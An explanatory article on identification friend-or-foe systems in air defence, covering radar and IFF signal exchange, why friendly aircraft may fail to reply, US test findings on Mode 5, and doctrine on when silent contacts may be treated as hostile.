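# Identification friend-or-foe failures and the assumption of hostility in automated air defence

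## How air defence decides what a radar contact is

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio question-and-answer system that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft and ships. An interrogator at a radar station or on a warship or fighter sends a coded challenge, and a transponder aboard a friendly craft sends back the correct reply. Air-defence units depend on this exchange because their radars and missiles reach far beyond the distance at which anyone could see an aircraft's markings. The system can only confirm friends. A hostile bomber sends no valid reply, but neither does a friendly fighter with a broken transponder or an airliner, which carries no military set. When a contact stays silent, a crew or a computer has to classify it by rule. One possible rule, the assumption of hostility, is to treat the contact as an enemy because nothing has shown it to be a friend. If that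 classification is wrong, the unit may attack its own or allied forces by mistake, which is called friendly fire, or destroy a civilian aircraft.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how much control people keep over air-defence systems, cites an estimate that 89 countries operate them. It divides a typical system into radars, a command module that processes the radar data, launchers, and the interceptors (missiles or shells) that destroy the target. Examples include Patriot, a ground-based missile system of the US Army; Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers; and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship at close range. Such systems usually also receive information from other radars on land, at sea and in the air over data links, the radio networks through which units share what they have detected.

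### Why radar needed a second signal

A radar sends out a radio pulse and picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance, the direction of the antenna gives the bearing, and successive echoes give course and speed. None of these measurements shows which side an aircraft belongs to, and opposing fighters of similar size return much the same echo.

Britain faced this problem in the first week of the Second World War. According to an article in the trade magazine European Security & Defence, Britain's Chain Home radars, a line of stations along the southern and eastern coasts, could detect aircraft about 160 kilometres away but could not tell British aircraft from German. On 6 September 1939, a radar fault made British aircraft flying inland look like a raid approaching from the sea. The Royal Air Force sent up fighters, and its Spitfires shot down two of its own Hurricanes, killing one pilot.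 With a means of identification, the controllers could have recognised the aircraft as British despite the radar fault.

Engineers were already working on a set that would identify friendly aircraft on radar. The first British version picked up the radar's pulse, amplified it and sent it back on the same frequency, with regular interruptions. This made a friendly aircraft's echo repeatedly lengthen and shrink on the operator's screen, or "flash", as *Memoirs of a Boffin*, by a member of the wartime IFF group, describes it. The set needed adjustment in flight and worked only about half the time. An improved version, the Mark II, went into RAF aircraft in 1940, according to the RAF Museum's *Battle of Britain* (2025), but the RAF began fitting it widely only as the battle was ending.

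Later equipment replaced the modified echo with a separate coded exchange. The interrogator is usually synchronised with a radar, so the reply appears next to the matching echo and the operator sees position and identity together. Air traffic control adopted the same principle, so airliners also carry transponders, but these do not answer the encrypted military challenge.

### From echo to launch

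Suppose an aircraft approaches a defended coast in wartime and nobody at the missile battery is expecting it. There are six steps between the first radar echo and the launch of a missile. Armed forces divide these steps in slightly different ways, so this section uses one set of terms throughout.

The radar first has to detect the aircraft. It needs a clear line of sight and an echo strong enough to stand out from the background, so terrain, weather and the radar's location all affect detection. Small, slow drones are hard to detect with equipment meant for larger, faster aircraft.

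A single radar echo might be only interference or a flock of birds. The system joins successive echoes into a track, its record of one object's position and movement. *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on countering air and missile threats (in the edition used until April 2023), requires a computer process or a human operator to evaluate detections before they become a track. Other units can then receive the track and refer to it by a common label.

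Classification then determines what kind of object the track represents, such as an aeroplane, helicopter, drone or ballistic missile. Software does most of this from speed, height and path, and an operator can question the result. If the software classes a track as an incoming missile, the crew has little reason to wonder whether a friendly pilot is aboard.

Identification is the attempt to establish whose a radar contact is. The usual labels are friendly, neutral, unknown and hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which rests on evidence about the object itself (an IFF reply, a sighting, a telltale radar signature), from procedural identification, which rests on whether the object keeps to agreed routes, heights and times. Either operators or software can assign the label, and Aegis ships and Patriot batteries both have an automatic identification function.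 According to the Joint Chiefs, automatic identification reduces the crew's workload and speeds the process when the sky is crowded, but it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or an enemy receiving the protection due to a friend.

A commander must then decide whether to engage, and a hostile label does not automatically lead to a shot. The aircraft may be out of range, or another may be more dangerous. The rules of engagement, which set when and against what force may be used, may forbid the shot, as may the standing order in effect (weapons free, tight or hold). American doctrine also divides the power to act into separate authorities that different people may hold. Identification authority is the power to assign the label. Commit authority allows a commander to order a unit to prepare, for instance by having a battery track and target the aircraft. Only engagement authority,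 the power to order a weapon fired at a particular track, permits the shot. The theatre air-defence commander may keep engagement authority in a quiet region, but a regional or sector commander may receive it when hostilities are close or under way, because passing messages through a long chain of command takes time that the battery does not have.

Launch is mostly automated. The command module calculates where the interceptor can meet the target, the launcher fires, and the guidance system steers the interceptor toward the target. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the system on and off for more than 35 years.

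An error at one step carries into the next. If the track is false or the classification wrong, an officer can apply the rules of engagement correctly and still order the wrong shot. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, found that such incidents usually follow a chain of mistakes, and that correct information at any point in the chain could have prevented them. IFF is a way to supply that information at the identification step.

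### What silence can mean

How much the information is worth depends on which answer comes back. A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the codes needed to produce one. The absence of a reply is a different matter. It may come from

- an enemy;
- a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder or the wrong codes;
- an airliner, which has no military transponder;
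- a drone too small or too cheap to carry one.

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a response from a reliable system shows that the target is a friend, but a lack of response does not show that it is an enemy. By this reasoning, question-and-answer systems can only sort contacts into friends and unknowns. Finding the enemies among the unknowns takes other evidence, such as the type of aircraft, its engines, its radar frequency or the airfield it came from. None of this evidence is conclusive. In the Gulf War of 1991, for example, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the other side.

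In 1993 the Office expected most shooters to hesitate before treating silence as sufficient grounds to fire. *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, is more permissive, teaching that an aircraft that does not respond is classified as either "unknown" or "hostile". The same silence can therefore produce an unknown contact, which calls for more evidence, or a hostile one, which is already a candidate for a missile.

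### Two errors and very little time

A defender can mistake a friend or a civilian for an enemy and shoot, or mistake an enemy for a friend or a neutral and let the attacker through. A crew can make both errors less often if it has better evidence. If the evidence stays the same, any rule that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely, so the choice of rule depends on how much harm each error would do.

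The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with two kinds of defence. An aircraft carrier is a single ship of enormous value, and one attacker that gets through may put it out of action for a long time. During hostilities, the Navy would therefore treat an approaching aircraft as an enemy unless it proved itself friendly or at least harmless. Fighters defending a broad stretch of territory in Europe could presume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until something showed that it was not, because the targets there were dispersed and more fighters and missiles waited behind them to catch whatever they missed. Shooting down a friend was equally bad in both settings, but holding fire was riskier for the carrier.

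Holding fire also costs time, and simple arithmetic shows how little of it there may be. Take a low-flying aircraft that comes over the radar's horizon 30 kilometres away at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The defenders cannot use all of them. Say they want to hit it no closer than 9 kilometres out, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, during which the aircraft covers another 3 kilometres, so the launch must come while the aircraft is still 12 kilometres away. If tracking and classification take 15 seconds, the time left for identification and decision is

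(30 km − 12 km) ÷ 0.3 km per second − 15 seconds = 45 seconds.

If the aircraft flies twice as fast, the same calculation gives 10 seconds. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe a particular weapon. Repeating an IFF challenge or calling another headquarters uses up some of the original 45 seconds. Detecting the aircraft farther out leaves more time, which is why the Navy's manual calls for ships to detect and identify aircraft at the greatest possible distance.

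Ballistic missiles start from much farther away, but they still don't give the crew much time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give total flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud and six to seven for its Al Hussein, and a battery's own radar picks up only part of the flight. Hawley quotes an American general who described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", so the crew is not fresh and ready when it has to decide.

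Even people who want firm human control over weapons take the shortage of time into account. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but exempts time-critical defensive systems.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic engagement

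Militaries have responded to the shortage by automating more of the sequence. In manual engagement, people choose the target and direct the fire, though equipment may help them. US Navy gunners in the Second World War kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand, while a new gunsight corrected for the distance the target would travel before the shells arrived.

Semi-automatic engagement leaves the tracking, the calculations and often the proposed target to the computer, but a person must order the shot. In automatic engagement the system fires unless a person stops it. The plainest way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens when the operator does nothing: in semi-automatic mode the missile stays on its launcher, and in automatic mode it goes. Engineers speak of management by consent in the first case and management by exception in the second. (Some writers use "manual" for any mode in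 which an operator must authorise the launch, which takes in what Patriot crews call semi-automatic.)

The case for automatic engagement is strongest against ballistic missiles. Hawley, who is generally wary of automation, accepts that those engagements are too complex and quick for people to work through each step. The case is weaker against aircraft, because more kinds of object share the sky and misidentification is more likely.

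The modes are also harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. *Meaning-less Human Control* sets out five levels of human control, from people deliberating over each target to systems that attack with no human involvement. At one middle level, the system needs a person's approval before it attacks, and at another, the person has a short time to veto the attack. The study argues that at machine speed the first can in effect become the second. An operator who has ten seconds and little information beyond the computer's own label formally approves the attack, but has hardly more chance to find a mistake than one who can only veto it.

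Identification and firing are separate functions, and a crew may automate one without the other. A Patriot battery or an Aegis ship can require a human order for every launch while software decides which tracks appear on the screen as hostile. A person then decides whether to fire on a silent contact that software has already classified.

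## How IFF works and why a friendly aircraft may not answer

A friendly aircraft can appear silent because of a fault on board, a lost radio signal, a mistake at the interrogator, or a display that fails to show a received reply. Each of these failures occurs at a particular step in the exchange between interrogator and transponder, but an operator who sees only a contact with no reply cannot easily tell which one occurred.

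### One challenge and one reply

The Navy training manual *Identification Equipment* describes the exchange of signals in the Mark XII, the American IFF system that introduced encrypted replies. Newer equipment encodes the signals differently but follows the same steps.

The interrogator transmits a challenge on 1030 megahertz. Its antenna usually sits on top of the radar antenna and turns with it, so the challenge goes out in a narrow beam and only aircraft in that direction should reply. Some energy leaks out to the sides, and a nearby aircraft that replied to it would appear on the screen at several bearings at once. The equipment therefore suppresses replies to any challenge from outside the main beam.

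The aircraft's transponder receives the challenge through an antenna that works in all directions. In Mode 4, the older encrypted mode, the challenge consists of four synchronising pulses and up to 32 more that carry an encrypted "word". A cryptographic computer attached to the transponder checks the word and blocks the reply if the word is invalid. Otherwise, the computer works out the matching reply, three pulses whose timing carries the code, and the transponder transmits it on 1090 megahertz.

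A second cryptographic computer, at the interrogator, checks the timing of those pulses and turns a correct reply into a single pulse for display. To match that pulse to the right aircraft, the system locates the reply by bearing and delay, as a radar locates an echo. The round trip to an aircraft 150 kilometres away takes about a thousandth of a second. The interrogator sends its challenge slightly before the radar pulse, so the reply and the echo arrive close together. On the Navy's older screens, the operator saw the reply as a short slash just behind the echo, typically one nautical mile behind on a long-range radar. In later systems, software matches the reply to the aircraft and labels the track as friendly.

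An average search radar turns slowly enough for the interrogator to collect 30 or 40 replies from one transponder in a single sweep, so losing a few rarely matters. Under the manual, however, operators must send Mode 4 challenges on demand rather than continuously, partly because continuous challenges interfere with the display of other modes. An operator may challenge an unknown contact several times, and should challenge an assumed hostile at least twice, once on detection and again before weapons release. After a valid reply, the operator need not repeat the challenge unless the radar loses the track. A contact may therefore lack a friendly mark because nobody has challenged it yet.

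### The modes and what encryption adds

A mode is a format for the challenge and reply. Military transponders can handle several, and an interrogator can alternate between them.

| Mode | What the reply carries | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of 32 codes | General or mission identification |
| 2 | One of 4,096 codes | Identifying a particular aircraft or ship |
| 3/A | One of 4,096 codes | Air traffic control, military and civilian |
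| C | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet | Air traffic control, military and civilian |
| 4 | An encrypted reply | Confirming a friend (older system) |
| 5 | An encrypted reply, with room for further data | Confirming a friend (current system) |

In Modes 1, 2 and 3/A, the crew sets a number on the transponder, which sends that number in reply to any correctly formed challenge. An enemy who overhears the number can copy it. Replies in these modes and in Mode C also look alike, so the interrogator can tell them apart only by recording which mode it has just sent.

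Encryption makes the correct reply depend on a secret key. When the interrogator and transponder share this key, the interrogator can check a reply against its own challenge, and an enemy without the key should be unable to produce a valid reply. The transponder also checks the challenge, so an enemy who transmits a made-up one should get no reply and should not be able to locate the aircraft that way.

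Encrypted IFF works only if the interrogator and the transponder both hold the right key at the right time. Mode 4 used a new code each day. The Navy's equipment stored two codes, one for the current period and one for the next, and the operator chose between them with a switch. In Mode 5 the code changes every few seconds, according to Aviation Today's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft IFF Mode 5 Mandate Next June* (2019). Allied air forces also depend on American authorities for the keys to equipment they buy from the United States. Under an older policy of the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), Mode 4 keys came from a joint American office, and buyers could get only a test key for Mode 5 until US forces had begun using it. An allied aircraft could therefore have a working transponder but lack the current key.

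Mode 5 can also carry a code for the aircraft's nation and a number for the individual platform, according to the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. When aircraft fly close together, their replies may reach the interrogator at the same moment and garble each other. Mode 5 adds a short random delay before the transponder replies, which spreads the signals out. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report for fiscal year 2014, describes this delay. It was published by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses whether new equipment works under realistic conditions.

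### The Mode 5 final challenge

Pilots sometimes stop their transponders from replying because each reply is a radio transmission that an enemy might detect. Without those replies, the aircraft loses its protection from its own side's missiles.

Mode 5 has a special challenge, which the US military calls lethal interrogation, that a unit sends as a last attempt to get a reply before firing. As DOT&E describes the design, a friendly transponder replies automatically even if the pilot has left it in standby, the setting in which it has power but does not answer ordinary challenges.

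Breaking Defense quotes a director at Raytheon, which makes the equipment, who called the final challenge before firing probably the most important improvement in Mode 5. He had a commercial interest, but the feature does address a real weakness of Mode 4, in which a transponder on standby gave no encrypted reply. It helps only aircraft equipped with Mode 5, which still need power, a working transponder and a valid key, and the signals still have to get through. The firing unit must also have software that can send the challenge and use the answer, and an operator or the system must send it before the missile leaves.

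### Where the exchange breaks down

The table below lists the main failures by where they occur. It covers only friendly aircraft that carry a military transponder, which excludes airliners and small drones. "Repeating" means that the same interrogator sends a new challenge a few seconds later.

| Place | Failure | Who can notice | Does repeating help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Transponder has lost power or broken down | The pilot, if a warning light or self-test still works | No |
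| Aircraft | Transponder holds a wrong or expired code | A friendly unit that tests the aircraft's reply earlier in the flight; the pilot may get no warning | No, until the crew corrects the code |
| Aircraft | Pilot has the transponder off or in standby | The pilot, from the switch or a caution light | Not with an ordinary challenge; the Mode 5 final challenge can work in standby |
| Aircraft | Wing or fuselage blocks the antenna | The interrogating crew, if replies come and go | Often, once the aircraft turns |
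| Radio path | Aircraft is too far away or behind terrain | The interrogating crew, from the aircraft's position | Yes, if it comes closer or into view |
| Radio path | Other signals interfere | The interrogating crew, from clutter or an alarm | Sometimes |
| Radio path | Replies from several aircraft overlap | The interrogating crew, if the display shows raw replies | Sometimes, as the aircraft separate |
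| Interrogator | Equipment has a fault | The interrogating crew, from an alarm or because known friends also fall silent | Rarely; another interrogator may help |
| Interrogator | Interrogator holds the wrong key | The interrogating crew, if all known friends fall silent | No, until the crew loads the right key |
| Interrogator | Crew or software sends no challenge | The interrogating crew, from the challenge indicator | Yes; the challenge is what was missing |
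| Ship or battery | System attaches the reply to the wrong track or to none | An operator who compares the reply with the track, or another unit with a different picture | Sometimes; not if the software repeats the error |
| Ship or battery | Display is stale or leaves the reply out | An operator who checks another display or another unit | Usually not, because the reply has already arrived |

A wrong code is particularly awkward because it can prevent a reply even when all the equipment works. *Identification Equipment* describes a caution light that comes on when the transponder receives a valid Mode 4 challenge but doesn't reply, for instance because it is in standby or has no code loaded. The light stays off when the computer holds the wrong day's code. With yesterday's code, a friendly challenge fails the computer's check, so the computer blocks the reply as it would for an enemy challenge.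 The pilot can go on believing that the transponder works, and the crew on the ground can repeat a correct challenge without getting a reply.

A transponder also cannot reply if it loses power, which a British inquiry thought was the most likely explanation for the missing IFF replies from the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The aircraft's position can also interrupt the exchange between a working interrogator and a working transponder. According to the manual, a later transponder, the AN/APX-100, has fewer missed replies because aircraft carry it with two antennas, so one can often reach the interrogator when the aircraft's angle hides the other.

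When replies overlap, the screen can show less than it would for a single reply. If two coded replies arrived together, the Navy's older decoders suppressed the readout to avoid showing a doubtful code. Operators could sometimes recover the codes by switching to the raw signal and examining the pulses one by one, but this took time and skill. Replies triggered by other interrogators cause a related problem, and a filter removes those that are not synchronised with the ship's own challenges.

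Even when an aircraft's transponder works correctly and its reply reaches the ship or battery, the reply can fail to reach the person who needs it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the investigation of USS Gettysburg, a Navy cruiser that shot down an American fighter in 2024, recorded stale IFF video and missing Mode 5 displays. What working equipment displays also depends on its settings. The Navy's older decoder showed only the modes its operator had selected, and while it was challenging in Mode 4, the other modes disappeared from that part of the screen.

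If another electronic challenge would not settle an aircraft's identity, a controller can sometimes do so by voice radio. The Navy manual lists standard phrases for this. "Negative squawk four" tells a pilot that no Mode 4 reply has arrived, and "check squawk four" asks the pilot to make sure the transponder is using the current key. A controller can also ask the pilot to press a button that adds a distinctive mark to the reply in the ordinary modes, which shows which contact is the pilot's aircraft. The controller needs a radio link to the pilot and enough time to use it.

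### The chance of a usable reply

A crew benefits from IFF only if every link in the exchange works. The chance of a usable reply from a friendly aircraft is therefore a product:

chance of a usable reply = A × I × R × D

A is the chance that the aircraft's transponder is on, working and loaded with the right key. I is the chance that the interrogator works, has the right key and sends a challenge. R is the chance that the challenge and the reply both get through clearly. D is the chance that the system attaches the reply to the right track and displays it in time. Each is the chance given that the earlier links have worked.

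Take the following invented values, which don't describe any real system: A = 0.97, I = 0.99, R = 0.95 and D = 0.98. Then

0.97 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.894.

Every link works at least 95 times in 100, yet about 11 friendly aircraft in 100 give no usable reply.

Now let the crew challenge each silent aircraft a second time. Suppose that a radio failure is a matter of chance on each attempt, while a failure in any other link persists. The chance that the signals get through at least once rises from 0.95 to 1 − 0.05², or 0.9975, and the product becomes

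0.97 × 0.99 × 0.9975 × 0.98 = 0.939.

After two challenges, about six friendly aircraft in 100 still have not answered. A third challenge barely changes the result, because repetition cannot fix nearly all of the remaining failures. If the crew treated each failure as independent, it would expect only about one friendly aircraft in 90 to miss two challenges in a row. The true figure in this example is more than five times as high. A dead transponder or a wrong key makes both challenges fail, so two unanswered challenges are not two independent pieces of evidence.

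Real radio failures would not be fully independent either. An aircraft behind a hill stays there for more than a few seconds, and the interrogator usually sends many challenges during each sweep, so the briefest interruptions already have little effect. The second challenge therefore helps less than the calculation suggests.

The Mode 5 final challenge can get a reply from some of the friendly aircraft that would otherwise not answer. If one of the three aircraft failures in every 100 comes from a transponder left in standby, the final challenge raises A from 0.97 to 0.98 and the overall chance from 0.939 to about 0.948, so the crew can recognise about one more friend in 100. The gain would be much larger on a mission where most pilots were keeping radio silence.

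An average failure rate also doesn't show that failures cluster. If a squadron loads the wrong key, none of its aircraft will answer, and an interrogator with the wrong key will get no answer from any friendly aircraft. The share of friendly aircraft that don't answer may be well below the average on most days and far above it on a bad day.

### What the Pentagon's testers found

The Pentagon tested Mode 5 between 2009 and 2016 and found problems in several of these links, most persistently where the new IFF equipment connected to the larger weapon systems.

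In July 2009 the Navy planned a full operational test with all four services, but reduced it to a preliminary assessment because the Air Force's F-15s were not ready. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* reported false targets, reliability below the required level, poor compatibility with Aegis destroyers, and targets that swapped track identities. A swap can cause both kinds of error at once by moving the friendly label from a friend to an enemy.

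The full test followed in October and November 2011. Mode 5 performed significantly better than Mode 4, and its individual components met their targets. But DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*, for fiscal year 2012, listed short battery life, difficulty loading cryptographic keys, and anti-tamper features that were too easy to set off. The problems in connecting Mode 5 to Aegis were more serious and "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". Identification data also did not pass accurately and promptly through the network that Navy ships and aircraft use to combine their radar tracks.

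The Navy approved full production in July 2012. NAVAIR, which runs the programme, states in *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* that the testing had found Mode 5 "Effective and Suitable". But bad weather had cut the test short, and DOT&E considered the data sufficient to judge the Navy's components but not the performance of the whole network of ships, aircraft and interrogators. Even if a transponder passes testing on its own, it must also work with someone else's interrogator, software and display.

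A larger exercise in June 2013 addressed part of that gap. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF*, for fiscal year 2013, describes two weeks of trials off the US East Coast in which American and allied aircraft, using equipment from different manufacturers, flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. The final results were good for most participants. Transponders and interrogators on F-15s, F-16s, several types of helicopter and the Army's Sentinel radar worked together, and the trials revealed no new faults in Mode 5 itself.

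Patriot and Aegis did less well. DOT&E found deficiencies in how both challenged other platforms, recorded the details in a classified assessment, and wanted both systems to take part in another joint test. Both also needed to use the final challenge better. The safeguard was therefore weakest in two of the systems most likely to fire at a distant track, where it matters a great deal. The Aegis ship could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong, though the Navy later corrected them. Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over the Link 16 data link because they had not all adopted the same version of the message standard, so a friend that one unit had recognised could remain unidentified to another.

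Patriot had a longer history of trouble. In ground tests in 2009, according to DOT&E, it misclassified some targets and engaged others that it should have left alone. The Army could not test Mode 5 in those tests, so these errors are not evidence against it. A later software version, PDB-8, was meant partly to improve Patriot's Mode 5 capability. DOT&E's *Patriot* reports that in tests from July 2015 to July 2016, the IFF function instead sent too many challenges and performed worse than in the previous version. Excess challenges give a friend more chances to reply, but they also provoke more replies, which can interfere with one another.

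The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in an operational test, which ended in November 2017. DOT&E's *PAC-3* for fiscal year 2017 reported classified shortfalls in effectiveness and found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The following year's *PAC-3* judged PDB-8 comparable to its predecessor or better overall, but left the details to a classified report and gave no separate result for IFF. The public summaries show that a fault existed and that the Army tried to repair it, but not whether the repair worked.

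These findings are up to 17 years old and describe equipment and software that the services have since changed. They are good evidence that an identification system can fail even when the transponders work, but they are not a basis for estimating how often a Patriot battery or an Aegis ship misses a friendly reply today.

### Fielding and testing since 2018

DOT&E still had all Mode 5 development and integration programmes under oversight in fiscal year 2018, and the Pentagon planned to declare the system fully operational in fiscal year 2020. In June 2020, according to Collins Aerospace, the responsible American office stopped producing Mode 4 keys and required all systems to convert to Mode 5. After that, an American aircraft with only Mode 4 equipment could not get a current key.

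The equipment did not arrive everywhere by that date. BAE Systems received certification for a Mode 5 transponder for the F-22 fighter in November 2020, according to ADS Advance's *BAE Systems receives certification for F-22 Identification Friend-or-Foe capability* (2020). Defense Mirror's *Pentagon Certifies F-22 IFF Transponder Built By BAE Systems* gave 2021 as the planned date for its release to the fleet. NAVAIR, however, has announced the 10,000th unit of the Navy's common Mode 5 transponder, which is intended for nearly every type of Navy, Army and Coast Guard platform. Collins Aerospace lists Mode 5 interrogators on American and foreign Patriot systems, on Sentinel radars, and on the Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS), the Army's new radar for Patriot missiles.

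Testing of the systems around the interrogator continues. The Army's user test of the next Patriot software, PDB-8.1, slipped from June 2021 to a projected date of March 2022, and DOT&E issued its report in December 2023. In *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, part of its latest annual review, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), DOT&E rates the new radar "not currently suitable" because it has low reliability and crews need a long time to set it up and move it. The rating applies to the radar as a whole and does not identify an IFF fault. The Army still planned to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027.

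The newest Sentinel radar, the A4, went through the first phase of its operational test between February and April 2025. DOT&E's *Sentinel A4 Radar* criticizes the trial for having no production-standard radars, no realistic network, and none of the weapons meant to fire on the radar's data. Such a test can show little about whether identifications pass correctly from the radar to the launcher crew. The Army scheduled a second phase for early 2026, again without the main launcher the radar is supposed to support.

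Aircraft IFF equipment is also still being replaced. In October 2026, BAE Systems announced certification of the AN/APX-127(V)1, a combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16. According to D'Urso (2026), in *BAE Systems' New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration*, it fits the same space as three older models, which should make it easier to install. The company told D'Urso that the certificate covers the unit alone, and that the US Air Force can now begin tests aboard the aircraft. Those tests will have to show whether the unit works with the F-16's power supply, antennas and displays.

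## What doctrine says about a contact that does not answer

Under American and NATO doctrine, a missing IFF reply is not enough by itself to classify a contact as hostile. It removes one way of proving the contact friendly, so the crew has to rely on other evidence and on rules the theatre commander has approved. Those rules can still lead to a hostile classification, and under the most permissive standing order a crew may fire at a contact that has not been classified as hostile.

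The main American text is JP 3-01, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). Commanders must follow it unless they judge the circumstances exceptional, and it overrides the individual services' manuals where they conflict. The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition on 6 April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists what the Air Force changed in its own doctrine after comparing it with that edition. The only change to the definition of combat identification (describing an object accurately enough to decide whether to fire) was from "attaining" to "achieving". This suggests continuity, but a definition is only a small part of the rules, so the 2017 provisions described here may have changed in detail.

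NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control*, dated March 2024, is also British doctrine, because Britain issues the same text under the authority of its Chiefs of Staff.

### When a crew may assume hostility

The Joint Chiefs want crews to get the most confident positive identification they can, and an IFF reply is only one way to get it. Crews can also identify an aircraft by sight, by its radar signature, by a position report it sends over a data link, or by an authenticated voice report that a controller matches to the radar contact. They can therefore still positively identify a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if, for example, its Link 16 terminal works.

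Without such evidence, the crew falls back on procedural identification. The crew assumes that an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the airspace rules. If it breaks them and nobody has positively identified it, it "may be assumed hostile".

That rule has two conditions, and a missing reply affects only one of them. An aircraft that doesn't reply but flies the right route at the right height and time has broken no airspace rule, so the crew should presume it friendly. The word "may" also allows for judgement. The theatre commander approves the identification criteria for each operation and can require more evidence than a broken airspace rule before anyone labels an aircraft hostile.

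The two conditions can have the same cause. Suppose enemy fire damages a fighter's electrical system. The pilot loses the transponder and perhaps the radio, and may also have to fly home by the shortest way, too low or too slowly for the assigned route. One hit thus removes both the positive and the procedural evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The Joint Chiefs require airspace plans to include procedures for recovering aircraft that cannot identify themselves, but the air defence crew must be able to recognise such an aircraft.

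Crews can also identify a silent aircraft by formation assessment, which applies the identity of one aircraft to others that appear to be flying with it. The Joint Chiefs describe this as "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk of both kinds of error. A silent friendly aircraft gains protection from flying beside an identified friend, but it might be labelled hostile if it is chasing an enemy bomber. Planners are supposed to limit the risk by setting careful criteria for how close together the aircraft must be.

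### Labels between friend and hostile

Military displays and data links commonly divide the four usual labels further into seven.

| Label | Meaning | How a silent aircraft might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the track | The radar has only just detected it |
| Unknown | The crew has examined the track and cannot decide | No other evidence points either way |
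| Assumed friend | Behaviour or origin suggests a friend | It keeps to an approved return route |
| Friend | Evidence confirms a friend | A data-link position report replaces the missing reply |
| Neutral | The aircraft belongs to neither side | It matches an airliner's flight plan |
| Suspect | Behaviour or origin suggests a possible enemy | It leaves the route and turns toward a defended base |
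| Hostile | The track meets the operation's criteria for an enemy | Another radar has followed it from an enemy airfield |

The intermediate labels let a crew record a suspicion without treating it as a finding. A suspect track can justify another IFF challenge or sending a fighter to look, while the crew reserves the hostile label for tracks that meet the full criteria. The consequences of each label vary by operation, because the commander approves both the criteria and what each label means for opening fire.

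Units use different data-link standards and displays, so they may not all see the same identity information about a track. The Joint Chiefs therefore advise planners to consider limiting the number of identity labels, to reduce confusion and the risk of friendly fire. But if a force drops "suspect", its crews have to label doubtful tracks either "unknown" or "hostile", and that choice may decide whether a battery can shoot.

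The Navy training manual *Identification Equipment* allows either label for an aircraft that does not respond and gives no test for choosing between them. JP 3-01, which takes precedence, links the assumption of hostility to the violation of an airspace rule. The training manual is better read as naming the two possible results and leaving the criteria to the commander's orders.

Those criteria take the form of an identification matrix, a logic tree that is used to sort each track for as long as the track exists. If the crew cannot identify a track as friendly, the next steps may depend on its position, the rules of engagement and the weapons order in force. The 2017 manual refers commanders to a handbook shared by the four services for details. The current version of the handbook is *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (April 2023), published by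 ALSSA, the organisation that writes such shared procedures. Downloading it from ALSSA requires an account on Intelink, a US government network. ALSSA held meetings on a revision in 2025.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

Whether a unit may shoot at a track also depends on the standing order, which American forces call the weapons control status. The Joint Chiefs define three:

- **Weapons free** is the least restrictive. A unit may fire at any target "not positively identified as friendly" under the current rules of engagement.
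- **Weapons tight** is the normal status. A unit may fire only at targets identified as hostile under those rules.
- **Weapons hold** is the most restrictive. A unit may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

Under weapons free, a crew may fire at an aircraft that does not answer because nobody has shown that it is a friend, whereas under weapons tight the crew may not fire until the aircraft has been shown to be an enemy. Weapons free therefore in effect includes an assumption of hostility, even though the screen still labels the aircraft "unknown".

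The definition of weapons free allows fire at aircraft "not positively identified as friendly". Taken literally, that includes a silent aircraft on an approved route, which is presumed friendly only by procedure. The rules of engagement for the operation have to exclude this case, for instance by forbidding fire at any aircraft that keeps to a return route.

The area air defence commander, who runs air defence across the theatre, sets these orders and can vary them by place, weapon and type of threat. A commander might declare a weapons-free zone around important government buildings and keep the surrounding airspace at weapons tight, so a silent aircraft becomes a permitted target when it crosses the boundary. American forces generally pass the orders by voice and text chat rather than over the data links that carry the tracks. A crew can therefore have an up-to-date air picture and still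 be following an old order.

The warning level is separate from the weapons order. White means that an air or missile attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. According to the Joint Chiefs, a change of level should prompt commanders to consider changing the weapons order but should not dictate any particular action. A battery that is at red but weapons tight is still not allowed to fire at an unknown aircraft.

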